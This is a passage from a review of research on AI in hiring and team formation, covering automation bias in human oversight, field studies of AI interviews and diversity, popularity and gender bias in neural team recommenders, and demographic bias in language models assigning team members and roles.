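In the paper's best-known result, people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time when the AI was severely biased and the jobs were high-status. Without advice, they would have chosen mostly white candidates about half the time, so the advice changed roughly four decisions out of ten. The 90% figure is therefore not the share of the AI's recommendations that people accepted.

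The AI's advice influenced even participants who considered it poor. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants' chance of choosing mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status seemed to make less stereotyped choices, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

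The experiment's conditions made it unusually easy for the AI to influence people. The candidates were almost equally qualified and the participants had nothing at stake, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. Recruiters who know the job and see real differences between candidates might follow it less often.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The HR professionals chose between pairs of people who had earlier done a five-minute arithmetic task, and earned more if the person they picked had done well. The bankers chose whom to trust with a loan. Some participants had no AI support, others had a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used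 both and strongly favoured men.

These professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the AI clearly recommended one candidate, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although always following the advice would have earned most of them more money. The advice still affected whom they chose overall. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic one they favoured men. They were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

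A reviewer can ignore a tool most of the time and still pass on its bias. Suppose she follows the tool in one decision out of ten and otherwise chooses men and women equally often. If the tool always recommends the man, men will get 55% of the places. She will have disagreed with the tool in 45% of her decisions, so frequent disagreement is poor evidence that human review is working.

### Is a human decision a safeguard?

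Employers often answer concerns about bias by saying a human makes the final decision. According to a 2024 survey that Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite, only 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act asks providers to make users aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The experiment with HR and banking professionals suggests that awareness may not be enough, although it warned them about the model's bias rather than their own tendency to trust it.

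The best evidence for human review comes from the Danish job portal Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters could check or skip the AI's recommendations before doing their own search. They compared women's chances of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

| Candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
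| Contacted after the recruiter skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| Found and contacted in a search after checking them | 0.88 |
| All contacted when the recruiter checked them | 0.85 |

The recruiters made the AI's list more balanced, and achieved even better balance when they then searched for themselves. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone. The advantage over AI alone is convincing, because the recruiters improved on the AI's list. The advantage over recruiters working alone, 0.85 against 0.81, is less certain, because recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, and the AI's lists were already slightly more balanced for the jobs they checked. The study also measures whom recruiters contacted, not whom employers hired.

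Unlike many reviewers, the recruiters at Jobindex could search the whole database. A manager who sees only a shortlist can't bring back a qualified woman whom the software has removed. The recruiters' search results also hid names and photos, whereas participants in the experiments could see or infer each candidate's race or sex.

An employer that relies on human review should therefore show reviewers some of the people the tool rejected, and have them record their own opinion before they see its score. To test whether the review works, the employer could hide the recommendations for a random sample of jobs and compare who gets hired. If women or Black candidates make up a different share of hires when the recommendations are visible, the tool is affecting the decision, even if a person officially makes it.

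## Have AI hiring tools increased diversity in field studies?

In experiments on technology recruitment, AI tools have moved women up the ranking of applicants, and one tool also moved Black and Hispanic applicants up. None of these experiments shows that an employer then hired more people from these groups. Researchers disagree about whether AI assessment attracts women or puts them off. There is very little evidence about what happens after people start the job.

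A hiring tool can affect who applies, who finishes the application, who scores well, who reaches the shortlist, who gets the job and who stays. A gain in diversity at one stage can disappear at the next, so it matters which stage a study measured.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two experiments run while recruiting a web developer in the US, one on applicants and one on the people who rated them. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) advertised three US technology jobs. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI program that holds a live conversation with applicants for junior technical jobs, and *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested one with applicants for customer service jobs. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke,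 2026) used a simulated job market. The table shows what each study found about AI or automated interviews. A dash means that the main results include no comparison at that stage.

| Study | Applies | Finishes | Scores well | Reaches shortlist | Gets the job | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci | – | More women, fewer men | Smaller gap between men and women | More women (simulated) | – | – |
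| Avery, Ip and colleagues | – | Fewer people, especially women | Women and minorities higher | More women and minorities (on paper) | – | – |
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | Fewer women and men | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aka and colleagues | – | Slightly fewer women | – | Younger people | – | – |
| Jabarian and Henkel | – | – | – | – | More people, groups combined | More people, groups combined |

### Who applies

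Irlenbusch and colleagues asked 1,191 people in the UK, about half of them women, to do some arithmetic and then write a short job application about it. Each person could take £4 for certain or apply for the "job", which paid £16 to the best-rated of four candidates and nothing to the others. They made this choice four times, once for each kind of assessor.

| Assessor | Women who applied | Men who applied |
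|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who had seen GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, given a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the human assessor with GPT-4o made both men and women less likely to apply. The paper describes the effect as stronger for women, but its main tests examine each sex separately, and the two declines differ by only 1.4 percentage points. Women's share of applicants would have fallen from 49.7% to 48.5%, so AI assessment reduced the number of applicants but barely changed the gender mix. When a person made the final decision, the decline was small enough that it could be due to chance.

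Most of those who withdrew had avoided competition earlier in the experiment by choosing a fixed payment per sum over a winner-takes-all contest. GPT-4o gave its highest scores to the women who had avoided competition, but only 19% of them applied to be assessed by it. (The paper says they applied least often, but its figures show a lower rate, 16%, for the men who had avoided competition.) An employer that announces AI screening might therefore lose some of the women its tool would have rated most highly.

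Real applicants have more at stake than £16, so the size of the effect may differ for them. What an employer says about its tool probably also affects who applies. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite experiments in which qualified women held back from applying when they knew an algorithm might be biased, but applied as often as men when researchers had removed the bias.

### Who finishes the application

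The most encouraging result for AI comes from a web-developer vacancy that Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised in late 2021. They invited all 726 people who had expressed interest, 24% of them women, to type answers to five interview questions. In the invitation, they told some people, chosen at random, that AI would assess their answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would.

| | Told a hiring team would assess them | Told AI would assess them |
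|---|---|---|
| Women who finished | 52% | 69% |
| Men who finished | 60% | 48% |
| Women's share of those who finished | 22% | 29% |

Women went from 9 points behind men to about 22 points ahead. But the rise in their share of finishers was not statistically significant, and about half of it came from men dropping out. In a separate survey of 129 US technology workers, women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a human assessor than from AI. This expectation could explain why more women finished, but not why fewer men did.

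In 2024, Avery, Ip and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the earlier study, made the same comparison with more than three times as many people and got a different result. They invited 2,535 applicants to an *asynchronous interview*, in which people record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. The invitation again said whether AI or people would assess the answers. Telling applicants that AI would do so improved women's completion rate relative to men's by only about 2 points, with a standard error of 4. That is compatible with no effect and rules out anything close to the 27 to 30 points estimated in the earlier experiment.

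The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Participants typed into a chat box in one and spoke to a camera or microphone in the other, and ChatGPT came out between the two, which may have changed what people expect of AI. The first result may also have been partly chance, since only about 175 women took part. Either way, announcing that AI will assess applicants isn't a reliable way for an employer to attract women.

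The recorded interview itself had a much larger effect. Avery, Ip and colleagues also asked 667 applicants only to click a link confirming they were still interested, and invited 94 to a live Zoom interview. Of the applicants in each group, 85% clicked the link, 68% completed the Zoom interview and 40% completed the recorded interview. Asking for a recorded interview instead of a click therefore lost the employer 53% of the applicants who would otherwise have continued.

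Men and women were equally likely to click the interview link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete the recorded interview. This made the remaining pool about 5 percentage points more male, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers found no similar pattern by race. Strong applicants dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else. Among the tenth with the best CV scores, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed the recording.

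To find out why people leave, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those who saw the recorded version thought the employer had invited a larger share of applicants (35%, against 21% for the live version), which would mean more competition. They also rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, against 7.8).

The experiment can't show whether recorded interviews deter women more than live ones do. It compared recorded interviews with clicking a link, which takes less effort than any interview, and its Zoom group was too small to compare men and women.

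Conversational AI interviews don't seem to solve the problem. Aka and colleagues invited applicants to a 30- to 40-minute interview with a program built by the recruitment platform micro1, and 75% never completed it. In the first version of their paper, they report that women were 1.5 points more likely to drop out than men with similar education and experience. They also calculate that applicants spent about 45 hours for every hour the tool saved recruiters, and warn that this could deter people with inflexible schedules.

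### Who scores well

For their second experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci recruited 507 people who worked in the US technology industry, most of whom had experience of hiring. Each rated two men and two women from the web-developer applicants from 0 to 100. One group saw the applicants' first names, another saw the names and a score from the AI tool, and a third saw neither.

With names alone, men scored an average of 2.9 points higher than women. When the AI score was added, the gap was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The tool had given women an average score of 32 and men 30.

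The paper concludes that the AI scores closed the gap, but the drop in the average gap from 2.9 to 1.1 could be due to chance. The change was statistically significant only near the top of the ratings, the range that matters most for hiring. It was clearest among raters who believed that men are better web developers. Without the AI score, they marked women 5.6 points lower than men, compared with 0.6 points lower with it.

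The raters didn't simply copy the tool, as only 8% of their ratings were within five points of its score, but seeing its low scores lowered their average rating from 73 to 56. Hiding applicants' names also left almost no gap (0.2 points), so an employer could have got much the same benefit without AI.

In the 2024 experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues had the AI score 1,019 completed interviews using only the transcripts. Its developer had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. The researchers also hired four professional recruiters to score the same interviews from the recordings, using the same criteria. The table shows how far each group's average score was above or below the overall average, in standard deviations. "Minority" here mostly means Black or Hispanic, because the researchers grouped Asian applicants with white ones.

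| Applicants | Recruiters' score | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Men | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Minority | −0.09 | +0.12 |
| White or Asian | +0.06 | −0.06 |

The scores alone can't show that the AI was fair and the recruiters were biased. Recruiters may have marked women down because of how they looked or sounded, or the AI may have overvalued ways of phrasing an answer that are more common among women. The recruiters had the recordings and the AI had only the words, so the difference in scores could come from who did the scoring or from what information they had. Asking some recruiters to score transcripts would separate these two effects.

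### Who reaches the shortlist

Avery, Ip and colleagues then compared the people in the top quarter of each set of scores.

| | Everyone who finished | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% |
| Minority | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The share of women is 15 percentage points higher on the AI's list than on the recruiters' list, and the share of minority applicants is 7 points higher. The paper reports even larger gaps for the top tenth, but that comparison is misleading because the recruiters' list is much longer than the AI's. The recruiters gave so many people the same high score that their "top tenth" contains exactly the same people as their top quarter.

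A list with more women can still have unequal selection rates. By these figures, the impact ratio for men on the AI's list is about 0.65, well below the four-fifths threshold, while the ratio for women on the recruiters' list is about 0.84, above the threshold. An auditor applying the rule would therefore flag the AI for its treatment of men but would not flag the recruiters.

To test whether the AI's scores measured ability better than the recruiters' did, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. For the recruiters' scores, the difference was 3.9 points, and it fell to 0.9 when the researchers took the AI score into account. They found no sign that the AI score worked better for one sex or race than another.

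The recruiters' habits may explain part of the difference. Their first score for an applicant largely determined the rest, whereas the AI's scores for different answers varied more. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores were between 3 and 4 out of 5, and their scores became less predictive later in the day.

Even so, the AI's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job is also an imperfect measure of ability, because it depends on what other employers think. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform. If some of the applicants' later employers screened them with its AI, the score would predict who got hired even if it measured nothing useful. Aka and colleagues found a much weaker link between passing micro1's AI interview and finding a job. Five months after applying, 23% of applicants who had passed reported a new job,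 compared with 21% of those who had failed.

#### Two effects in opposite directions

The 2024 experiment found that automation made women less likely to complete the interview but more likely to be selected if they did. To see which effect is larger, suppose an employer invites 100 men and 100 women to an interview and shortlists about a quarter of those who complete it. The example uses completion and selection rates close to those in the experiment.

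| | Men who finish | Women who finish | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's share of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap in completion, recruiters score | 40 | 40 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 46% |
| Recorded interview, recruiters score | 42 | 37 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 43% |
| Recorded interview, AI scores | 42 | 37 | 8.4 | 11.5 | 58% |

Women's lower completion rate reduces their share by about 3 points, while AI scoring raises it by about 15. This assumes that the women who dropped out would have scored as well as those who stayed. Women dropped out because of the recorded interview, regardless of who would score it, so an employer might avoid that loss and still benefit from AI scoring by choosing an interview format that fewer women abandon and having AI score the transcripts.

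The best-known claim in this literature is that AI can more than double the fraction of top applicants who are women. It comes from a simulation in which Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci combined their two earlier experiments. Around the 90th percentile of ratings, women's share rose by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%. Those figures imply a rise from about 5% to about 12.5%, which is still only about half of women's 24% share of the people who had expressed interest. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and few applicants were near the top. Closer to the middle, the whole gain came from more women and fewer men finishing the application, a response that hardly appeared in the 2024 experiment.

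They also estimate that using an AI tool would leave fewer women at the top than using no AI only if the tool were substantially biased against women. But this assumes that applicants and raters would behave the same way regardless of the tool's bias.

The researchers made these lists by sorting scores, and nobody hired from them. A manager who agreed with the recruiters could still turn down the extra women, just as managers can turn down the women on a balanced shortlist.

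### Who gets the job, and who stays

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment follows applicants furthest through the hiring process. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that it covered 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines, where the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions used its own AI interviewer. The firm received 70,884 applications. According to Zhao and Wei, the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 of these to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two, and the main results compare the 53,660 that were assigned an AI or human interviewer without a choice. Human recruiters judged every interview and decided whom to hire.

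In the 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%. All three figures are for all applicants, not just those hired. Job starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, so people who started work after an AI interview were probably about as likely to stay for a month as those who started after a human interview. In the 2026 version, they add that the people hired were no less productive.

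These results combine men and women of all ethnic groups, so they don't show whether the workforce became more diverse. The extra offers could have gone mostly to groups that the firm already hired in large numbers.

Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, that applicants in the experiment who were interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination half as often as those interviewed by a human. That is encouraging, though a fall by half could mean from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The finding also covers only the interview, not whether people felt included after they joined a team.

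Aka and colleagues followed applicants as far as the final interview in two experiments. In one, 1,108 people completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly chose which recruiters would see the results. The hiring manager, who didn't know which recruiter had picked whom, passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the AI report and 29% of those chosen without it. In the other, about 34,500 people applied for a junior developer job, and a randomly chosen group of them had to take the AI interview. The pass rate among finalists was 20 points higher with the AI interview, a similar improvement, but there were only 70 finalists. The difference was 19 people passing instead of 12, which chance could explain.

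Those pass rates measure the quality of the finalists, not their diversity. The clearest demographic effect in the study was on age and experience. People who ranked higher with the AI than with a conventional CV score had an average of 2.7 years of experience and an average age of 24, while those who ranked lower averaged 5.6 years of experience and were 27 on average. The AI's rankings help people early in their careers, whose CVs contain little information about them, but could also make a young workforce younger.

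Aka and colleagues cite two older studies of job tests that looked at hires. Autor and Scarborough studied shops and found no evidence that standardised tests harm minority applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overrode a test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Neither study tested the kinds of AI that employers use today.

There is very little evidence on what happens after hiring. Only one of the five recent studies follows people once they start the job, and it reports retention for a single month. None includes promotion or inclusion at work among its main results. An employer that wants to know whether women hired with an AI tool stay as long or advance as quickly as men would have to collect its own data.

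One obstacle is that such studies have to be very large. Suppose 30% of the people a firm hires are women, and an AI tool would raise this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,400 hires with the tool and 1,400 without it. The Fortune 500 firm described earlier hired about 0.6% of its applicants, so it would need more than 200,000 applicants for each group. Retention takes longer to measure because researchers have to wait to see who leaves. Scores are much easier to measure, since every applicant who finishes has one.

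### Would the results hold for other employers?

An AI tool can look better or worse depending on what a study compares it with. Aka and colleagues compared shortlists made with an AI interview against shortlists made from CVs and a CV score. Their results show that an interview adds useful information, but an interview with a person might have added as much. Jabarian and Henkel's comparison with human interviewers is more informative. Avery, Ip and colleagues compared AI with four recruiters from one firm, who may be more or less biased than recruiters at other employers.

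Most of this evidence also comes from technology jobs, where women are scarce and any tool that favours them makes the workforce more balanced. In the 2024 experiment, women made up 21% of applicants for the programming job, 41% for web design and 71% for content creation. Raising women's scores would therefore bring the programming shortlist closer to an even split but push the content creation shortlist further from one. The published shortlist figures combine all three jobs, so they don't show how much of the gain came from jobs where women were in the minority.

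Vendors were closely involved in some of the research. *Better Together* has four authors, two of them affiliated with micro1, whose AI interviewer the study tested. Jabarian and Henkel depended on a firm that was testing its own product. Avery, Ip and colleagues were more independent. They were funded by the Australian Research Council and tested a commercial tool on applicants they had recruited themselves. Vendor involvement does not make the results wrong, and in both of Aka and colleagues' experiments the hiring managers did not know how the finalists had been chosen. But a company whose tool reduced the share of women hired would have little reason to let researchers study it.

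Both Avery teams and Irlenbusch and colleagues published their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to report only the outcomes that suit them. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) is their trial's entry in a public registry. But registration doesn't cover the tests that vendors run privately and never publish. Outside researchers found the disparities at pymetrics only because the company had let them analyse its records.

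## Do models that recommend team members repeat the patterns of past teams?

Models trained on past teams tend to repeat those teams' patterns. They favour people who have already been on many teams, who are mostly men in male-dominated data. Language models choose members less predictably, but recent ones give different roles to men and women with the same skills. Programs that search for a team under explicit rules can avoid both problems, but they balance only the attributes included in their rules.

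### From optimisation to neural networks

Models that recommend team members pick, from a large pool, people who together have the skills a project needs. Saeedi and Fani trace the history of these models in *Neural Shifts in Collaborative Team Recommendation*. The earliest programs used operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, to find the best set of people within limits such as a budget, but did not account for who worked well together. Later programs searched a collaboration network, in which a link joins two people who have worked together, for a group that covered the skills and could communicate easily. This method gives an advantage to people who already have contacts.

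Newer programs learn from records of past teams. *Graph Neural Team Recommendation An Integrated Approach* represents each past team as a star, with links from the team to its members and the skills it needed. For a new team, the model predicts the missing links to people. Thang, Hosseini and Fani (2025), in *Translative Neural Team Recommendation*, treat the task more like translation, turning a list of skills into a list of people. They found this more accurate than an older neural approach on four large datasets.

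### How a neural recommender chooses

The older approach is the easiest to follow. In the film recommender that Loghmani and Fani studied, a film's genres serve as the required skills. Their basic model works like this:

1. It receives the genres as 23 numbers, with a 1 for each genre the film has and a 0 for the others.
2. A layer of 100 artificial neurons combines these numbers.
3. The output layer gives each of 2,011 people a probability of being on the team.
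4. The *k* people with the highest probabilities become the recommended team.

During training, the model learns to give higher probabilities to people who worked on each past film and lower probabilities to people who didn't. Saeedi and Fani point out that the standard datasets contain no unsuccessful teams, so researchers invent some, for example by treating popular people who were not on a team as wrong answers. The model therefore learns who was on past teams but not how well those teams worked.

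This model can't score newcomers because its output layer covers only people in the training data. Loghmani and Fani also left out people with few films, which cut the pool from 876,981 people to 2,011. The remaining people had worked on an average of 62 films. Loghmani and Fani call anyone above that average popular, so even their "nonpopular" group includes many people with long careers.

### Why the same people keep coming out on top

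A person's probability is roughly the share of past teams with those skills that included them. Suppose a firm has run 200 database projects, and one specialist worked on 40 and another on 20. Their probabilities are about 20% and 10%, so the model always ranks the first specialist higher. If there is only one place, the second specialist never gets it, and the gap grows when the firm retrains the model on the new teams, an effect called popularity bias. Experience is reasonable to value, but a count of past teams doesn't show whether someone was chosen more often because of ability or because they had more opportunities.

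Gender imbalance can arise in the same way, even at a firm that has never preferred men for its teams. Suppose 20 men and 5 women are database specialists, and each works on two projects a year. The men have been there for ten years and have 20 past projects each. The women have 6 each, because the firm only began hiring women three years ago. The model ranks all the men above all the women, so a recommended team of five is all male, whereas a random team would include one woman on average. Deleting gender from the data would not change the ranking, because the model never used it.

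### A measure that rewards repetition

Loghmani and Fani tried to reduce popularity bias with the re-ranking algorithms that LinkedIn's researchers developed. The table shows the results for their basic model. A lower NDKL means the mix is closer to the target.

| | NDKL | Accuracy (NDCG at 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.232 | 1.06% |
| Trained model, re-ranked | 0.028 | 0.25% |
| Random choice | 0.007 | 0.31% |

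Re-ranking algorithms removed most of the popularity bias but made the model less accurate than random choice. Loghmani and Fani concluded that these algorithms don't work for team formation.

But accuracy here means matching past teams. For each film in the test, NDCG at 10 is higher when more of the real cast and crew appear among the model's top ten names, and when they appear nearer the top. A team with none of those people scores zero, even if it would have made an equally good film. The measure therefore penalises any departure from past choices, including those that re-ranking is supposed to produce. It can't show whether the re-ranked teams would have done worse work.

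Even the trained model rarely named a real team member. Its ten recommendations included one for about one film in 15, compared with about one in 50 for ten random names. The model's only input was a film's genres, and nearly half of the films had just one. With so little information, the best way to match past teams is to name the people who appear most often in that genre, so the test encourages popularity bias.

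The fall in accuracy is also larger than it should be. With these targets, the simplest algorithm leaves the model's first choice in first place, yet accuracy for the top two places fell by more than 80%. Re-ranking also raised the NDKL of the random lists from 0.007 to 0.037. A problem with the set-up could explain both results, so the study is weak evidence that fairer teams must be less accurate.

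### Later work on gender

*Adila* (Ghasr Loghmani, 2024), a later paper by the study's first author, had more encouraging results. It tested corrections for both popularity and gender bias on two large datasets. The uncorrected models strongly favoured men and popular people. Re-ranking algorithms that use some randomness reduced these biases substantially while keeping the teams about as accurate.

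Re-ranking alone fell short when the bias was extreme, as in data with 95% men and 5% women. One difficulty is that, with a 5% target, an algorithm such as LinkedIn's DetGreedy would not require a woman until 20th place, so a recommended team of five could still be all male.

Other methods change how the model is trained. Saeedi and Fani describe one that increases the penalty when the model gives a low probability to a woman who was on a past team. The usual penalty for giving a real member a probability of *p* is −ln(*p*), so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.6. Multiplying the penalty by five for women raises it to 8, so training does more to increase the woman's probability. The larger penalty can't help women who have never been on a team, so one version also trains the model to give higher probabilities to randomly chosen women.

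Barzegar, Kurepa and Fani (2025), in *Adaptive Loss-based Curricula for Neural Team Recommendation*, address popularity bias by changing the order of the training data. Models usually see the data in random order and learn too much about a few dominant people. Their method starts with popular people, who are easy to learn about, and moves on to less popular people, who are harder. *OpeNTF2 Fairness aware Graph Neural Team Formation* (2026) presents software that, unlike earlier software, combines fairness methods with the newer graph and sequence models.

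### When a language model picks the team

A manager can also paste profiles into a language model and ask it to pick a team. Nakano, Shimari and colleagues tested this in *Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?* (2024), using GPT-4 and real profiles from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They repeatedly gave the model eight profiles, two each from the US, India, Nigeria and Poland, and asked it to choose six people. Its choices imply selection rates of about 65% for Americans, 75% for Indians, and 81% for both Nigerians and Poles.

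The researchers then swapped the locations and left the rest of each profile unchanged. With a US location, the selection rate for Nigerian profiles rose from about 81% to 87%, and the rates for Indian and Polish profiles rose by about 3 points each. American profiles did slightly worse with a foreign location, but that change was not statistically significant. GPT-4 therefore chose Americans least often even though a US location was an advantage, so something in their short biographies must have counted against them. Anyone who looked only at the selection rates would have wrongly concluded that a US location was a disadvantage.

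Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Team*, ran a larger version with three models. They sorted 1,000 real GitHub profiles into groups of ten, with two people from each of five countries. Each model chose six people from every group and assigned each a task. The researchers repeated this ten times, for a total of 3,000 decisions. They then estimated the effects of pronouns and country, adjusting for features of each biography, such as its length and the technologies it mentioned.

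The table converts their results into chances of selection, based on an assumed 60% chance for a similar candidate from the US who uses he/him. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Difference from that candidate | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses they/them | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| Uses she/her | 54% | – | – |
| Lives in Nigeria | 69% | 70% | 68% |
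| Lives in Brazil | – | 70% | 68% |
| Lives in India | – | 70% | – |

The paper contradicts itself about geography. Its introduction says that Nigerians were less likely to be selected and Britons were consistently favoured, but its results show that all three models favoured Nigerians over both Americans and Britons. Its conclusion calls the geographic patterns inconsistent. The paper also says that female pronouns reduced the odds of selection, but this was true only of GPT-4o-mini.

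Some of these effects may be due to chance. The analysis treats the ten repetitions as independent, although each model was given the same people every time. If a model made nearly the same choices in all ten, the true margins of error would be about three times as wide as the reported ones. GPT-4o-mini's penalty for women and its preference for Nigerians would no longer be statistically significant. The penalty for they/them would still be significant, but people who use these pronouns may also write different biographies. Swapping the pronouns on the same profiles, as Nakano and colleagues did with locations, would show whether the pronouns themselves cause the penalty.

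The researchers picked the three models partly because they were cheap to use. All three are now old, so current models may choose differently.

### Who gets which role

Being fairly selected for a team matters less if other members get the best work. Parziale and colleagues report that the models gave women more communicative and supportive tasks and men more technical ones, but their detailed results don't fit this description well. Relative to coding, DeepSeek and Claude were much less likely to give clerical tasks to people who use she/her than to people who use he/him, and DeepSeek was also less likely to give supportive tasks to people who use she/her.

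Women were most clearly disadvantaged in organisational tasks, which are linked to project management. Relative to coding, all three models assigned these tasks to women less often than to men, with ratios of 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.19 for DeepSeek and 0.24 for Claude. GPT-4o-mini and Claude assigned them to Nigerians less than half as often as to Americans, while all three models assigned them to Indians and Brazilians about two to four times as often as to Americans. The models seem to have favoured Nigerians when choosing team members but not when assigning organisational tasks.

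Parziale and colleagues build on *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests* (Treude and Hata, 2023). That study used the translation program DeepL to translate sentences about 56 software tasks from English into Finnish, which has one word for "he" and "she", and back into English. "She tests" always came back as "he tests", while "she elicits requirements" came back with "he" only 6% of the time and otherwise with "he/she" or "he or she". This shows which words DeepL associates with men, but not whom a model would choose for a job, because the study did not ask a model to assign tasks.

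The strongest evidence on roles comes from a study of newer models. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to sort fictitious classes of 28 students into four teams: core development, interface design, databases and quality assurance. Only the students' names indicated their sex and nationality. The researchers moved the names between sets of qualifications, and each model made 11,200 assignments. The table shows men's odds of being assigned to core development rather than interface design, divided by women's odds.

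| Information about each student | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 8 | More than 100 | 20 |
| Name and year of study | 5 | 25 | 14 |
| Name and skills that suit both teams | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Providing students' skills greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it. If half of the women with both sets of skills went to core development, the last row would mean that 72%, 74% and 59% of the men did. An instructor would struggle to notice this without comparing many assignments, because 99% of the students with listed skills went to a team that suited them.

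The models treated interface design as work for beginners, though it is not inherently easier than core development. When given students' year of study, they assigned first-year students to interface design and final-year students to core development. First-year students' odds of being assigned to interface design instead of core development were at least 250 times those of final-year students. When given only names, the models were also more likely to choose quality assurance over core development for women than for men.

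Every student in this experiment got a place on a team, so a measure of access to teams would show perfect equality. Only the names in these profiles revealed a student's sex, so an instructor could prevent the bias by replacing them with numbers, though real profiles often contain other clues.

### Diversity as a rule

An organisation can instead write its goals into an optimisation problem. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if person *i* joins the team and 0 otherwise, and let *c*ᵢ be the cost of hiring that person. A program could then look for the team with the lowest total cost,

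minimise the sum of *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

subject to two constraints: at least one member has each required skill, and the team has equal numbers from groups A and B.

Loghmani and Fani cite a proof that fair team formation is NP-complete, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. A program can easily check whether a team meets the rules, but it may have to search through an enormous number of teams to find the best one. Finding the cheapest team that covers a list of skills is already hard without a fairness requirement, so fairness isn't the main source of the difficulty.

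Loghmani and Fani call the problem too hard to solve in practice, but an organisation may not need the best possible team. *Two-Phase Simulated Annealing for Equitable Team Formation* (2026) describes software that grouped two cohorts of 119 engineering students in three to five seconds each. Simulated annealing starts with one arrangement and makes small changes, keeping those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the arrangement worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one.

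The software was designed to avoid leaving any woman alone on a team of men. Random assignment would have left someone isolated in about 15 of the 40 teams, and the software reduced this to none. But 75% to 85% of the students were men, so keeping women together left 19 teams with no women.

Rules become harder to write when they cover several characteristics. In *Diverse Group Formation Based on Multiple Demographic Features*, Alqahtani, Gauch and colleagues (2020) chose committees for computer science conferences using gender, ethnicity, location, career stage and university rank. Their simpler method gave each candidate a point for every underrepresented group they belonged to and picked the candidates with the highest totals. They warn that this could produce an all-female committee with no members of ethnic minorities. Their alternative keeps a separate list for each characteristic and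 takes the top remaining person from each list in turn.

A team can also include the target number of people from each group but give one group most of the work and pay. Borges, Sahlgren and colleagues show this in *Multi-Objective Fairness in Team Assembly* (2023), using 1,211 freelancers and 600 projects. They paid each team member for every required skill that person had, and used made-up labels to divide the candidates into two equal groups. This table shows averages for three ways of choosing a team. The gap ranges from 0, when the groups are equal, to 1, when one group has everything.

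| What the program prioritised | Gap in numbers | Gap in pay | Cost of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest suitable person, one at a time | 0.48 | 0.61 | 23.3 |
| Equal numbers | 0.14 | 0.39 | 28.5 |
| All goals together | 0.14 | 0.11 | 39.1 |

When the program prioritised equal numbers, the average team was split roughly 57 to 43 between the two groups, but one group received about 70% of the pay. Because the labels were made up, neither group consistently lost out, but in a real organisation the lower-paid roles could go mostly to women. Adding equal pay and the other goals brought the pay split to about 55 to 45 without making the numbers less balanced, but made the average team 37% more expensive.

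## Do people build more diverse teams when an algorithm recommends teammates?

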